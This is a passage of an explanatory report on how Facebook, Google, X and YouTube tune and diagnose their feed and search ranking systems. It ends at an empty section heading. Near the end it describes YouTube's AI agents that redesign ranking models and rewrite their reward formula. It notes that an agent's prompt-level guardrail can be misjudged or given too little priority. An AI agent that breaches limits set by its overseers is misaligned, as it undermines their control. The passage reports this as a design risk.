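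The company dropped the worldwide version of the proposal at the last minute. An employee later explained that "the voice of caution" had won because Facebook did not want to treat some emotions as worth more than others. One reason for caution, which another employee had noted, was that anger might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes. That September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Public relations played a part in the choice of zero, as staff consulted the communications department on whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

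After the change, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. According to one of the documents, users' activity did not fall. If both findings are right, the old weight was inside the Pareto frontier, since Facebook could improve one metric without making the other worse. The three years of debate had been about a sacrifice the company did not need to make, at least in user activity.

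Facebook adjusted other weights at about the same time, so some of the improvement might have come from those changes. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had each been worth 15 likes.

The angry reaction was also rare. A document from 2020 lists 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points each, angry reactions would have supplied about 2.1 billion points, or roughly 2% of the total from those three sources. The magazine Reason complained that coverage of the angry reaction did not emphasise that "love" also counted for more than a like. That is a fair correction to the idea that Facebook singled out anger for a reward. But angry reactions were concentrated on political posts, where they could still supply a large share of the points.

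### Penalties that did not lower a post

Facebook also tried to limit harmful posts directly through *demotions*, which cut a post's ranking score so that fewer people would see it. If the software classed a post as harmful, the penalty removed 50% to 90% of its score, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the Post's reporting. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion.

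The table shows how the weakest and strongest penalties affect a harmful post in a hypothetical feed where the other posts score about 300.

| Score before penalty | After × 0.5 | After × 0.1 | Penalties that push it below 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 50 | Both |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | Only × 0.1 |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 100,000 | Neither |
| 1 billion | 500 million | 100 million | Neither |

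A penalty that multiplies a post's score by m pushes it below a rival with score R only if the original score is less than R/m. Here the original score must be below 600 for the weaker penalty and below 3,000 for the stronger one. A post that starts at a billion needs 22 halvings to fall below 300. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote about the penalties on political content.

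Each rule makes sense on its own. Scores have no upper limit because a cap would leave many of the best posts tied. A percentage penalty takes the same share from a post scoring 200 as from one scoring 400, while a fixed deduction of 250 points would wipe out the first and leave the second with 150. Percentages also let engineers apply a lighter penalty when they are less sure that a post is harmful. *Types of Content We Demote*, guidelines updated in July 2025 by Facebook's parent company, Meta, still makes the reduction depend partly on confidence and on the poster's past violations.

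The penalties failed because the two rules worked badly together. The engineers who chose a 50% cut needed scores to stay within a narrow range, but nothing kept them there. Other weights pushed scores up, and Facebook multiplied the weight of live video by as much as 600. A post whose score rises from 300 to 180,000 this way still has 18,000 points after a 90% cut.

One fix is to cap a harmful post's score before applying the penalty. With a cap of 500, the weaker penalty leaves at most 250 points, and harmless posts keep their scores and their order. The cap has to suit the penalty, since a cap of 1,000 would leave up to 500 points, more than a harmless post's 300. Compressing the scores instead doesn't always work. On a base-ten logarithmic scale, the harmful post's billion becomes 9 and the harmless post's 300 becomes about 2.5, so the harmful post still wins with 4.5 after losing half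 its compressed score.

Engineers could also leave the scores alone and impose a constraint on the result, such as "no demoted post may appear in the top half of a user's feed". This limit would hold whatever a post's score, whereas a percentage penalty works like a weight, so enough predicted engagement can outweigh it. Staff could also have monitored the limit by checking where demoted posts ended up, which would have exposed the fault. A count of the penalties the software applied would have looked normal throughout.

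In this case, people did fail to understand the system they had built. No growth target required an ineffective penalty, and the staff who relied on demotions had good reason to want them to work. Yet the arithmetic is simple once someone looks at the range of scores. Two teams can easily produce such a fault when each checks only its own rule, and someone can find it without understanding all 10,000 signals.

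### The ranking failure of October 2021 to March 2022

Facebook's engineers took much longer to explain a later fault. In October 2021 they noticed a sudden surge of misinformation in News Feed. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) draws on their internal report, in which they called the incident a "massive ranking failure". News Feed should have shown posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation to fewer people after fact-checkers reviewed the posts. Instead, views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide.

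The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. During this period the software also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Facebook had classed the problem as a level-one "site event", its second-highest category of emergency.

Meta's spokesman Joe Osborne confirmed that the company had "detected inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions" and traced them to a software bug. According to the internal documents, the bug had existed since 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Osborne said it had no "meaningful, long-term impact" on the company's metrics. In The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022), he also says The Verge "vastly overstated" the problem. By this account, the bug affected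 very few views because most posts are not eligible for demotion, and fact-checking labels, removals and other demotions continued to work.

The engineers' report and Osborne's reply could both be true. The engineers reported that as much as half of all News Feed views were potentially at risk, but a fault can be present in half of all views and change what appears in only a few of them. If repeat offenders' posts had made up one view in a thousand, a 30% rise would have brought them to 1.3 in a thousand. But Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*, points out that Osborne gave no data to support the claim of a negligible effect. Nobody outside Meta can check that claim without the number of extra views.

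Carpenter concludes that the platform is "too big, unmanageable, and unmotivated to act responsibly". Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months* takes the episode as a sign that the ranking is often opaque even to Facebook's own employees. The months it took to diagnose the bug support that reading. A bug that stays harmless for two years probably needs some other change to trigger it, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. But intermittent faults are hard to trace in any large program, because the evidence disappears each time they subside. The engineers did eventually find and fix the cause, so diagnosis was seriously delayed but not impossible.

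### Did staff lack understanding or permission?

James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz the platform had grown so complex that the company didn't understand how its 2018 change might backfire. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin write in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that employees regard ranking as "far too complex, too incomprehensible, to ever get the job done right".

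Some of the evidence that Facebook's ranking was too complex to understand is weaker than it looks. Gizmodo listed a September 2020 note under the heading *Facebook ranking ‘too complex’ to be understood*, but its author argued that users fail to understand demotions however Facebook explains them. That tells us little about whether engineers understand them. In a more relevant document listed by Cameron and colleagues, an employee laments the loss of an internal tool that had helped staff understand why a post ranked where it did. Losing such a tool makes faults harder to diagnose, but its existence shows that staff could once explain a post's rank to some degree, and that the company could have chosen to keep funding the tool.

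Complexity is a much weaker explanation for the dispute over reshares. One component of MSI, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the software predicted that people would comment on or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Facebook's data scientists identified this component as a cause of the spread of false content. They tested reducing its effect on political and health posts, found that this helped, and launched the change for both in spring 2020.

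Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other content. Stepanov wrote to colleagues in April 2020 that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Zuckerberg was in effect treating MSI as a guardrail. The company had introduced MSI as a proxy for meaningful contact between people, and protecting it now blocked a fix that staff had designed because the proxy was causing harm. A manager can reasonably refuse a fix with large drawbacks, but this refusal does not show that nobody could understand the system.

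An internal Facebook note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a month-long trial that staff planned in most of the countries, excluding the United States, that Facebook considered at highest risk of violence. Three test groups, together 3% of the experiment's population base, would each get a different change, and a further 1% would serve as a comparison. The first change slowed posts that were moving quickly down a chain of reshares, the second demoted posts at the second step of a chain or beyond, and the third removed downstream MSI for all content. None of the changes required software to judge what a post said, which mattered in countries where Facebook's classifiers worked poorly. Staff had already used the second change in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found that it reduced inflammatory content. They planned to judge the trial by its effects on inflammatory content, misinformation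 and "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

Facebook moved faster when a problem affected growth. According to a 2019 research note described by Metz, the company had found by April 2018, three months after the launch, that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September it was using a different balance of MSI and video in 11 countries. Users were telling Facebook in surveys by the summer of 2018 that their feeds had got worse, but the angry reaction was weighted more heavily than a like until September 2020. Daily use is easier to measure than the quality of a feed, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain why the 2019 proposals stalled, since the data scientists had their measurements by then.

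Staff had also recorded that the high weight on live video helped cause the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos. Facebook capped the multiplier at 60 immediately after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, so it could change the weight quickly once its leaders wanted to.

Some delays had causes other than growth goals. Staff attributed the delay over the angry reaction to a reluctance to rank emotions, and the demotion fault and the 2021 bug were technical problems. Nobody could have predicted in detail how publishers would adapt to MSI. But Facebook's staff were generally better at explaining harms and designing fixes than at predicting harms, and the best-documented delays came after they had a fix to propose.

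Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, defended the company's approach. "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited," he said, adding that the integrity team's job was to find those cases and reduce them. This is a reasonable way to run a system whose effects nobody can fully predict, as long as the team's fixes can take effect.

### What happened when the company wanted less news

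From 2021 Facebook set out to show people less news and political content. This tested whether managers could still steer the system when its leaders backed the change. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025, along with 7.9 billion reactions to them. For comparison, they collected posts by 21 pages unrelated to news, such as Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League.

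Average reactions to news posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose by about the same percentage. The news organisations did not post less. Two of the sharpest drops came around the time of changes that Facebook announced. Reactions per news post fell from 1,793 to 1,185 around the time Facebook extended the policy worldwide in 2022, and from 845 to 520 around the time it added further restrictions in 2023. When Meta ended the policy in January 2025, reactions rose from 633 to 1,193.

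The researchers estimated the policy's effect by comparing the change in reactions to news with the change for the other pages, assuming that both would otherwise have changed by the same proportion. This assumption is plausible because the two groups had followed similar paths before 2021. Reactions are only a proxy for how many people saw a post, and without random assignment the researchers could not rule out every other cause. Even so, the fall was large, confined to news and partly reversed when the policy ended, which is strong evidence that Facebook could steer the overall amount of news people saw.

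Facebook's control over which news users saw is less certain. During the policy, low-quality outlets lost the most visibility, but high-quality ones lost some too, and all ended up with similarly few reactions. After the policy ended, reactions recovered for low- and medium-quality outlets but not for the highest-quality ones. Talaga and colleagues could not tell whether the new ranking favoured the outlets that recovered or whether the start of Donald Trump's second presidency had drawn more people to them.

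## Does keeping a ranking system understandable keep it manageable?

Facebook's engineers could read the weights in their ranking formula, but the models that produced the weighted predictions were much harder to understand. A company can avoid this problem by building its ranking from parts that engineers can inspect one by one, as Google did for web search. X, formerly Twitter, took the opposite approach in 2026 and relied mostly on one large learned model.

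### Google's hand-made signals

The US government's antitrust case over Google's search business made Google's method public. In calls early in 2025, Google engineers Pandu Nayak and Hyung-Jin Kim explained the ranking to James Allan, a computer scientist acting as an expert in the case, with Google's lawyers on the line. Notes from these calls became court exhibits, which the US Department of Justice published as *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) and *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025).

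Google computes more than 100 *raw signals*, each of which measures something about a page or its fit with the query. Three basic ones are the links that point to the page, the words on it, and how long past users stayed there before returning to the search results. Software combines raw signals into *top-level signals* such as topicality (how relevant the page is to the query) and quality (roughly, how trustworthy it is). Each top-level signal is a weighted sum of logarithms:

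S = a₁ log x₁ + a₂ log x₂ + … + aₙ log xₙ

Each x is a raw signal and each a is its weight. With base-ten logarithms and a weight of 0.5 on links, a page gains 0.5 points when its links rise from 100 to 1,000, and the same amount when they rise from 100,000 to a million. This makes it harder for one huge raw value to outweigh everything else, which happened at Facebook when posts scored too high for demotions to work.

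Google also designs its signals to be *monotonic*, which means that each one affects ranking in only one direction. If more links help a page, adding links never hurts it. An engineer who adjusts a signal therefore knows at least which way each page's score will move.

Kim said that almost every signal is "hand-crafted", apart from RankBrain and DeepRank, which use language models. Engineers study the data, choose a curve, often an S-shaped sigmoid, and work out where its threshold should be. In the extreme case they pick the midpoint by eye, but for most signals they fit the curve statistically to page content, clicks and ratings from human evaluators. The signals are hand-crafted in the sense that each has its own curve, which someone can plot and change. One of Kim's examples is the box that offers help to people who search about suicide, which took a lot of work on curves and thresholds.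 The threshold has to be low enough for the box to reach people in danger, but high enough that it doesn't appear for people researching an essay.

He worked this way because "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". He contrasted this with Microsoft, which owns the rival search engine Bing. He said Microsoft uses machine learning to optimise very complex functions, so its engineers struggle to know where to look when something fails, and he thought deep learning had made this worse.

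### Finding a fault in a table of scores

Nayak demonstrated the benefit by searching for "james allan umass" and opening Google's internal debugging screen. The screen showed how the software had interpreted the query, for example by expanding "umass" to "University of Massachusetts". It also listed the ten results, with each result's total score and its score on every top-level signal. Engineers can pick any two results and compare them signal by signal.

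Suppose an engineer hears that a search about measles ranks a content farm above a hospital. This example and its numbers are invented. Content farms mass-produce cheap articles to carry advertising, and Kim recalled some that paid students 50 cents per article.

| Result | Topicality | Clicks | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content farm | 4.1 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| Hospital | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 9.5 |

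The farm's lead comes from its quality score, which ought to be low. Let quality be 0.5 × log(links) + log(trust rating). The hospital has 1,000 links and a trust rating of 100, which gives 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. The farm has a million links and a trust rating of 10, which gives 3 + 1 = 4. The engineer checks the farm's links and finds that most come from its own network of sites.

One repair is to flatten the curve so that links beyond 10,000 add nothing. The farm's quality falls to 3.0 and its total to 8.9, below the hospital's 9.5. The engineer also knows without testing that no page's score will rise and that pages with up to 10,000 links will keep theirs. But a national newspaper with a million genuine links loses one point, as the farm does. The engineer would have to run a test to find out whether that pushes the newspaper below worse pages on other searches.

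Some faults do not show up in such a table. An early Google signal compared how often users saw a link with how often they clicked it. Users click the top link partly because it is at the top, so the signal rewarded pages for the position Google had already given them. Every score would have looked consistent. An engineer had to realise that the signal measured the wrong thing, and then wrote a version that corrected for position.

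The table also doesn't show which searches to examine. Google learned from outside reports that the top result for "did the Holocaust occur" was a Holocaust denial page, and changed its ranking so that reliable pages came first.

A plain sum also has limits, because it treats each signal separately. Kim described sites that are trustworthy but too general to answer a narrow technical question well. Google therefore adjusts some quality scores to suit the query, so a page's quality score can differ between searches. Other components, called "twiddlers", reorder results after the software has selected them, so the total doesn't always determine a page's final position.

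All of this takes skilled work. Topicality was under constant development until about 2020, and Kim had started the page-quality team 17 years before the call.

Google had an interest in describing its work this way, because it was resisting proposals that would make it disclose search data to competitors. Both engineers stressed that its signals had taken great effort to build and that rivals could easily reverse-engineer them from the data. Kim was criticising a competitor, Microsoft, and gave no example of a fault that Bing's engineers failed to fix. The notes also give no figures for how quickly Google repairs its own faults. The debugging screen is better evidence, since Nayak showed it working, and the advantage of breaking a total into parts follows from the arithmetic. Nayak also claimed that a few hundred queries and their results would be enough to approximate some signals. This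 fits the design, because the simplicity that makes a curve easy to repair also makes it easy to copy.

### Learned signals inside Google's system

Google had already begun adding signals that nobody could inspect in this way. RankEmbed, for example, converts the query and the page into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they match. It is extremely fast and works well on common queries but can do badly on rare ones. On the debugging screen, such a signal would be a single number with no readable raw signals beneath it, so an engineer could see that RankEmbed had put the wrong page first but not why.

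Google's engineers tried to recover some of the lost transparency. They found they could break DeepRank's output into components that resembled the traditional signals, and that combining these with the traditional signals gave better results than before. A system called eDeepRank tries to make learned signals more transparent by splitting them into parts. Kim knew little about its details, and neither exhibit states how much of a learned score the parts explain. This matters because a fault may be in the part they don't explain.

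In January 2025 Nayak also said that Google was rethinking its search software "from the ground-up" and giving language models a larger role in finding, ranking and presenting results. Computing time was one constraint on the plan. Google's engineers described readable signals as a major advantage over rivals, but the company was prepared to give up some of it for better results.

### X replaces its features with a transformer

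Twitter (now X) first published its ranking code in March 2023. The repository lists dozens of components. SimClusters sorts users into communities, Real Graph predicts how likely one user is to interact with another, and Tweepcred rates users' reputations. A "light ranker" makes a first selection of posts, and a "heavy ranker" scores the selected posts. In *X just open sourced its algorithm*, helloai says the code has hundreds of hand-engineered features and compares it to a city that different teams built in layers over a decade.

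But the 2023 system was not readable in Google's sense, because the heavy ranker was already a neural network. People had designed its inputs but not how it combined them. Its predictions then went into a weighted sum. According to helloai, the weight was about −369 for a report by the user and +75 for a reply that the post's author engages with.

In January 2026 X published a replacement built around Phoenix, a *transformer* (the kind of neural network behind language models) adapted from Grok-1, a model from X's sister company xAI. Phoenix reads a user's history of likes, replies and other actions, and predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on a candidate post. Four of the 15 are negative: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is still a weighted sum of the predictions, as at Facebook.

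X (2026) wrote in the notes to its May release that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", and that this greatly simplified its data pipelines. Phoenix also scores each post without reference to the other candidates, which helps with diagnosis because an engineer can rescore a suspicious post alone and get the same score.

X kept many hand-written rules. Its January documentation lists ten filters that run before scoring and remove, among other things, duplicates, old posts and posts with words the user has muted. Two more run after selection and remove spam, violent content and repeated branches of one conversation. Between these two sets of filters, other steps lower the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The May release kept all of these and added code to place advertisements,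 as well as a service called Grox, which classifies posts by topic and checks them for spam and rule violations.

Neither release allowed outsiders to work out why a real post ranked where it did. PPC Land (2026) found that the January code came without the weights, the training data, the trained model or any advertising code. In May X supplied a small, trained two-layer model, which let people run the software but not reproduce X's rankings. nisalrenuja (2026), in *X For You Feed Algorithm*, found that the weights were missing from the code because they were settings that staff could change while the system was running. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes researchers who hold that view. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* called the 2023 release "highly redacted".

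The missing training data may matter more than the missing code. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, two models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. When a model learns relevance from users' behaviour, even X's own engineers can tell little about what it has learned by reading its code.

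### What X's managers could still adjust

Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like") that X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the release, lists the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability of that action, so some users were wrong to conclude that one actual report cancels 468 likes. A one-in-10,000 chance that a given user will report a post lowers its score by 0.0234 points, which a 4.7% chance of a like would offset.

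The same post describes five adjustments made to the score after the sum, most of which use numbers that somebody had to choose. For example, an author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, while a stranger's post keeps 75%. People were therefore still writing rules for the model's output after X had removed hand-made features from its input.

Managers used one of these rules against "ragebait", posts that attract attention by making people angry. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of the feeds of 715 American users, collected in September and October 2024, before Phoenix. The ranking tended to amplify posts whose values clashed with the users' stated values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on what users saw next. The study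 was observational, so it could not establish on its own that replies had this effect.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the team had known about the problem and that predicted replies were its largest source. In July 2026 X raised the weight on predicted replies for posts from friends. Bier said this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude but gave no data. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds that the change adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two people follow each other. With the August weights, two hypothetical posts would score as follows.

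| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's provocation | 2% | 4% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Friend's question | 10% | 2% | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The stranger's post scores (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 5) × 0.75, or about 0.16, before and after the change. The friend's post rises from 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, just below the stranger's, to 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, well above it. A stranger's ragebait therefore drops in the ranking only when friends have posted something the user might reply to. Users with no mutual followers get no benefit, and ragebait from a friend, with the same 2% and 4% probabilities as the stranger's post, would jump from 0.21 to 0.81.

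Bier called the change a "15x boost", but going from 5 to 20 is a fourfold increase. Outsiders can correct this only because X now publishes the weights.

The episode also shows a limit to diagnosis in X's design. Staff succeeded in tracing the fault to one prediction, but that prediction gives an angry reply and a friendly one the same value. To separate them, X would have to add another prediction or another rule, and it has been adding rules. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a marketer's reading of the December 2026 release, describes labels for posts designed to attract replies. X says predicted replies no longer count towards a labelled post's score, though the final switch for this is not in the public code. That release alone changed 211 files and added about 15,000 lines.

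Even published weights are easy to misread. Mick reports that X has raised the penalty on a predicted "not interested" several times.

| Date in 2026 | Weight on "not interested" | Increase in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| August | −43.2 | – |
| Late September | −47.52 | 10% |
| Mid-October | −52.272 | 10% |
| Early November | −53.07 | 1.5% |
| December | −55.72 | 5% |

The two equal steps of 10% suggest that someone was making adjustments and watching the effect. The penalty for "not interested" has become weaker relative to likes, although Mick concludes that it has grown. Its weight did increase, but only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, and the weight on a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 in August to 0.708 in December. One "not interested" offset about 86 likes in August and about 79 in December.

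### Which tasks become easier

Goals that don't concern users' behaviour are easier to state in Google's system than in X's. Google's engineers can build a signal for trustworthiness and give it a curve. Nayak said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks because people can manipulate them and they are a poor proxy for a good experience. X's model, Phoenix, predicts users' actions. X's managers can set the value of a reply in seconds, but they can value accuracy or civility only through a separate classifier or an action that happens to correlate with it.

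At Google, the effect of a change is easier to predict as long as the change is to a single curve. At X, the effect of changing a weight is just as easy to calculate for one post. The effect of retraining Phoenix is harder to predict, because retraining can shift every prediction at once, and the old weights then multiply the new predictions. Sculley and colleagues warned about this kind of entanglement, and removing hand-made features doesn't prevent it.

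Google's engineers can also trace a fault from the total to a top-level signal and then to a raw signal, while X's engineers can trace it only as far as the prediction. Noticing a fault depends much less on the design. *X is testing a tool* (Bell, 2026) reports that X has begun testing a feature that shows users whether X may have restricted their posts. Complaints from those users could reveal faults that X's staff would miss.

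X's design does best at correction, because staff can change a weight without retraining the model. The ragebait fix needed only one extra number. But such a fix works around the model's mistake without removing it, and each workaround adds a rule that staff must account for in later changes. Google's engineers can repair the faulty signal itself if it is hand-made, but they may need months of skilled work to find the right curve.

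Having fewer parts did give X some control. With fewer separate services, fewer teams can disrupt each other's work, and the company no longer has to maintain hundreds of features. But Phoenix learned its own version of the relationships between those features, and nobody can adjust one without retraining the rest. For people repairing a ranking, the number of parts matters less than how many have a plain meaning and can be changed separately. By that measure, Google's hundred-odd signals, most of which an engineer can plot as a curve, were easier to manage than one transformer. Each learned signal that Google adds reduces that advantage.

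## Can software balance the metrics, and what is then left for people?

Google's ranking is easier to inspect than X's, but at both companies people have to choose the numbers that set the trade-offs between goals, and revise them when the underlying models change. YouTube has given much of this work to software. One of its systems calculates the weights needed to keep secondary metrics above levels that engineers specify. Another uses AI agents (language models that can write code and run tools) to redesign the ranking model and choose which versions to test on users.

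### Turning guardrails into weights

In September 2025 Chang and colleagues introduced Automated Constraint Targeting (ACT), which YouTube has launched for several secondary metrics. Engineers specify the lowest acceptable level for each metric, and ACT looks for the smallest weights that reach those levels:

minimise ‖W‖² subject to Sᵢ(W) ≥ εᵢ for every secondary metric i

W is the list of weights, and ‖W‖² is the sum of their squares. Sᵢ(W) is the value of metric i when the software ranks videos with those weights, and εᵢ is that metric's guardrail. Videos keep their original scores when every weight is zero, so a metric that already clears its guardrail gets a weight of zero. ACT works out the weights from the guardrails, so a manager can set how far satisfaction may fall without deciding how many units of watch value it is worth.

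Running an A/B test for every possible weight would take far too long, so ACT estimates Sᵢ(W) from data it already has. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube picks two candidate videos at random, shows both in prominent positions and records how the user responds. For any trial weight, the software can calculate which video in each pair would have scored higher and average the metric over these winners. The random choice matters because ordinary logs mostly cover videos that the existing ranking favoured.

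This invented example has four pairs. The metric is the share of winning videos that users liked, and the guardrail is 50%. Each video's score is its original score plus w times a rating, from 1 to 3, of how likely the user is to like it.

| Pair | First video | Second video | Winner at w = 0 | Winner at w = 1 | Winner at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 1w, not liked | 4 + 3w, liked | First | Second | Second |
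| 2 | 6 + 2w, liked | 3 + 1w, not liked | First | First | First |
| 3 | 7 + 1w, not liked | 4 + 3w, liked | First | First | Second |
| 4 | 5 + 2w, not liked | 4 + 2w, not liked | First | First | First |
| Winners that users liked | | | 25% | 50% | 75% |

ACT would choose w = 1, the smallest of the three values that meets the guardrail. It can try the other values without showing anyone a new ranking.

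Trying every combination of weights soon becomes impractical as metrics are added. ACT therefore divides the metrics into small groups, tries every combination within one group while holding the other weights fixed, then moves to the next. It repeats the procedure regularly, for example every day, because models and users' behaviour keep changing.

ACT also calculates separate weights for each experiment, which makes A/B tests easier to interpret. If a new model raises watch time but lowers likes, engineers can't tell whether the model is better or has just traded likes for watch time. Once both versions meet the same guardrail on likes, the remaining difference in watch time is a fairer measure of the new model.

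Chang and colleagues tested ACT on a version of the ranking model that they had altered to lower a secondary metric. The metric fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with ACT, a drop about 83% smaller. That is still nearly three times the 0.8% by which routine retraining alone typically moves this metric. A second metric, which concerns how different video formats rank, changed by 0.39% with a fixed weight. With ACT it changed by 0.03%, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

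The comparison favours ACT because the alternative is a fixed weight, and an engineer who saw a 13% fall would presumably adjust the weight. The result still shows that software can make most of the correction without an engineer, which matters when many experiments each need their own weights.

The estimates from random pairs were fairly accurate. Across 100 past A/B tests, the estimated change in the first metric had a correlation of 0.82 with the change later measured from users' behaviour. Squaring that gives 0.67, so the estimates account for about two thirds of the variation between tests. The unexplained third may be one reason ACT didn't remove the whole drop.

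In live use, YouTube dropped the groups and used ACT to tune one metric at a time. This takes less computing, and it works because the guardrail metrics are only weakly correlated. If they interacted strongly, setting the second weight could push the first metric back below its guardrail after ACT had finished tuning it. Engineers checked this by reversing the order in which ACT tuned two metrics, and the weight for the first was the same. This is direct evidence of weak coupling in a very large ranking system, but only for one pair of metrics.

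ACT's estimate requires a version of each metric that applies to a single video, such as whether the user liked it. This rules out metrics such as how varied the feed is or whether the user will still be here next year. The formula also omits the primary metric, so it keeps the weights small without checking how much each guardrail reduces watch time. A manager who wants to know that shadow price has to measure it separately.

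Automatic correction can also hide a fault. If a broken model lowers a metric, ACT raises the weight and the metric recovers, so its chart looks normal. Engineers would need to watch the weights as well, since a weight that climbs day after day is a sign of a fault.

### Agents that redesign the ranking model

ACT adjusts weights in a formula that people wrote. Some of the same engineers have since automated work on the model itself. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on Google's Gemini language models that work in a fast loop and a slow loop. Both loops share a journal of past changes and their results.

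An *offline agent* runs the fast loop. It starts each day with the previous day's best findings and wakes every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs and score the results. It has three roles, each with its own instructions. One changes the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the ranking model during training. Another rewrites the architecture, the model's internal structure. The third changes the model's objective by editing the reward, the formula for the value that the model learns to predict and then maximises.

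The agent can score a new optimiser or architecture by how much it reduces prediction error. Prediction error doesn't work for scoring a new reward, because changing the reward changes what the model must predict. A model that predicts only clicks will make smaller errors than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier. For rewards the agent therefore uses proxy metrics, such as how closely the model's predictions match which videos people watch for a long time.

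An *online agent* runs the slow loop once a day. It ranks the candidates by their offline scores and any live results, and selects the top few for A/B tests. It trains those models, assigns users to them, collects the north star metrics and shuts down experiments that have dropped out of the top group. The results go into the journal, so a change that fails with users affects what the offline agent proposes next.

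The online agent's guardrail is a line in its prompt, "Keep Metric#3 ≤ +1%". In ACT, a guardrail is a condition in the code, and the software discards any weight whose estimate does not meet it. A line in a prompt gives less protection, because a language model can misjudge the evidence or give the instruction too little priority. The people who review the results afterwards have to catch any breach.

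The agents' most ambitious change was to the reward, the formula that defines how valuable a view is. People had chosen the north star metrics, but software rewrote this formula. The old version had the form (A + B) × C, where the letters stand for parts that YouTube has not disclosed. After analysing user logs, the agent added a multiplier that depends on whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. The multiplier falls as some measured quantity rises, but never below a set floor. Suppose it is 1 for an attentive viewer and 0.3 for someone who has left a video playing. A watch that used to earn 10 points from either viewer would now earn 10 from the first and 3 from the second.

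The table gives the measured effects of five changes to the ranking on YouTube's watch page, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Change | Effect on a YouTube-wide metric | Effect on a metric for this part of YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New architecture | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refined architecture | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
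| New reward multiplier | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Four reward settings | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

These effects are small, but so are those of most manual changes to a mature system. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the manual launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-wide metric, and 73% on the local one. Someone still has to decide which metric counts. The refined architecture, for example, helped its own part of YouTube without a detectable gain for YouTube as a whole, so it may only have moved viewing from one part to another.

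The four reward settings are the best evidence that software can balance metrics where people could not. Engineers had tried for several months to find values that improved both the YouTube-wide and the local metric, without success. The online agent found such values in two weeks, using only live results. The engineers knew what they wanted and could recognise it, but they failed at the search, which is the part of the work that suits software best.

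Wang and colleagues report, as order-of-magnitude estimates, 100 experiments a week with the agents and one to ten under the manual workflow. Part of the agents' success may therefore come from running more experiments, and comparing launches doesn't show how many each one took. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, not counting the computers that trained and served the models.

Engineers still do two steps. They give the offline agent an initial research idea, and at the end they review the metrics that the online agent has collected. Wang and colleagues put engineering time per experiment at zero hours, but that figure can't include the review.

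### Who sets the goal, enforces the limits and approves the change

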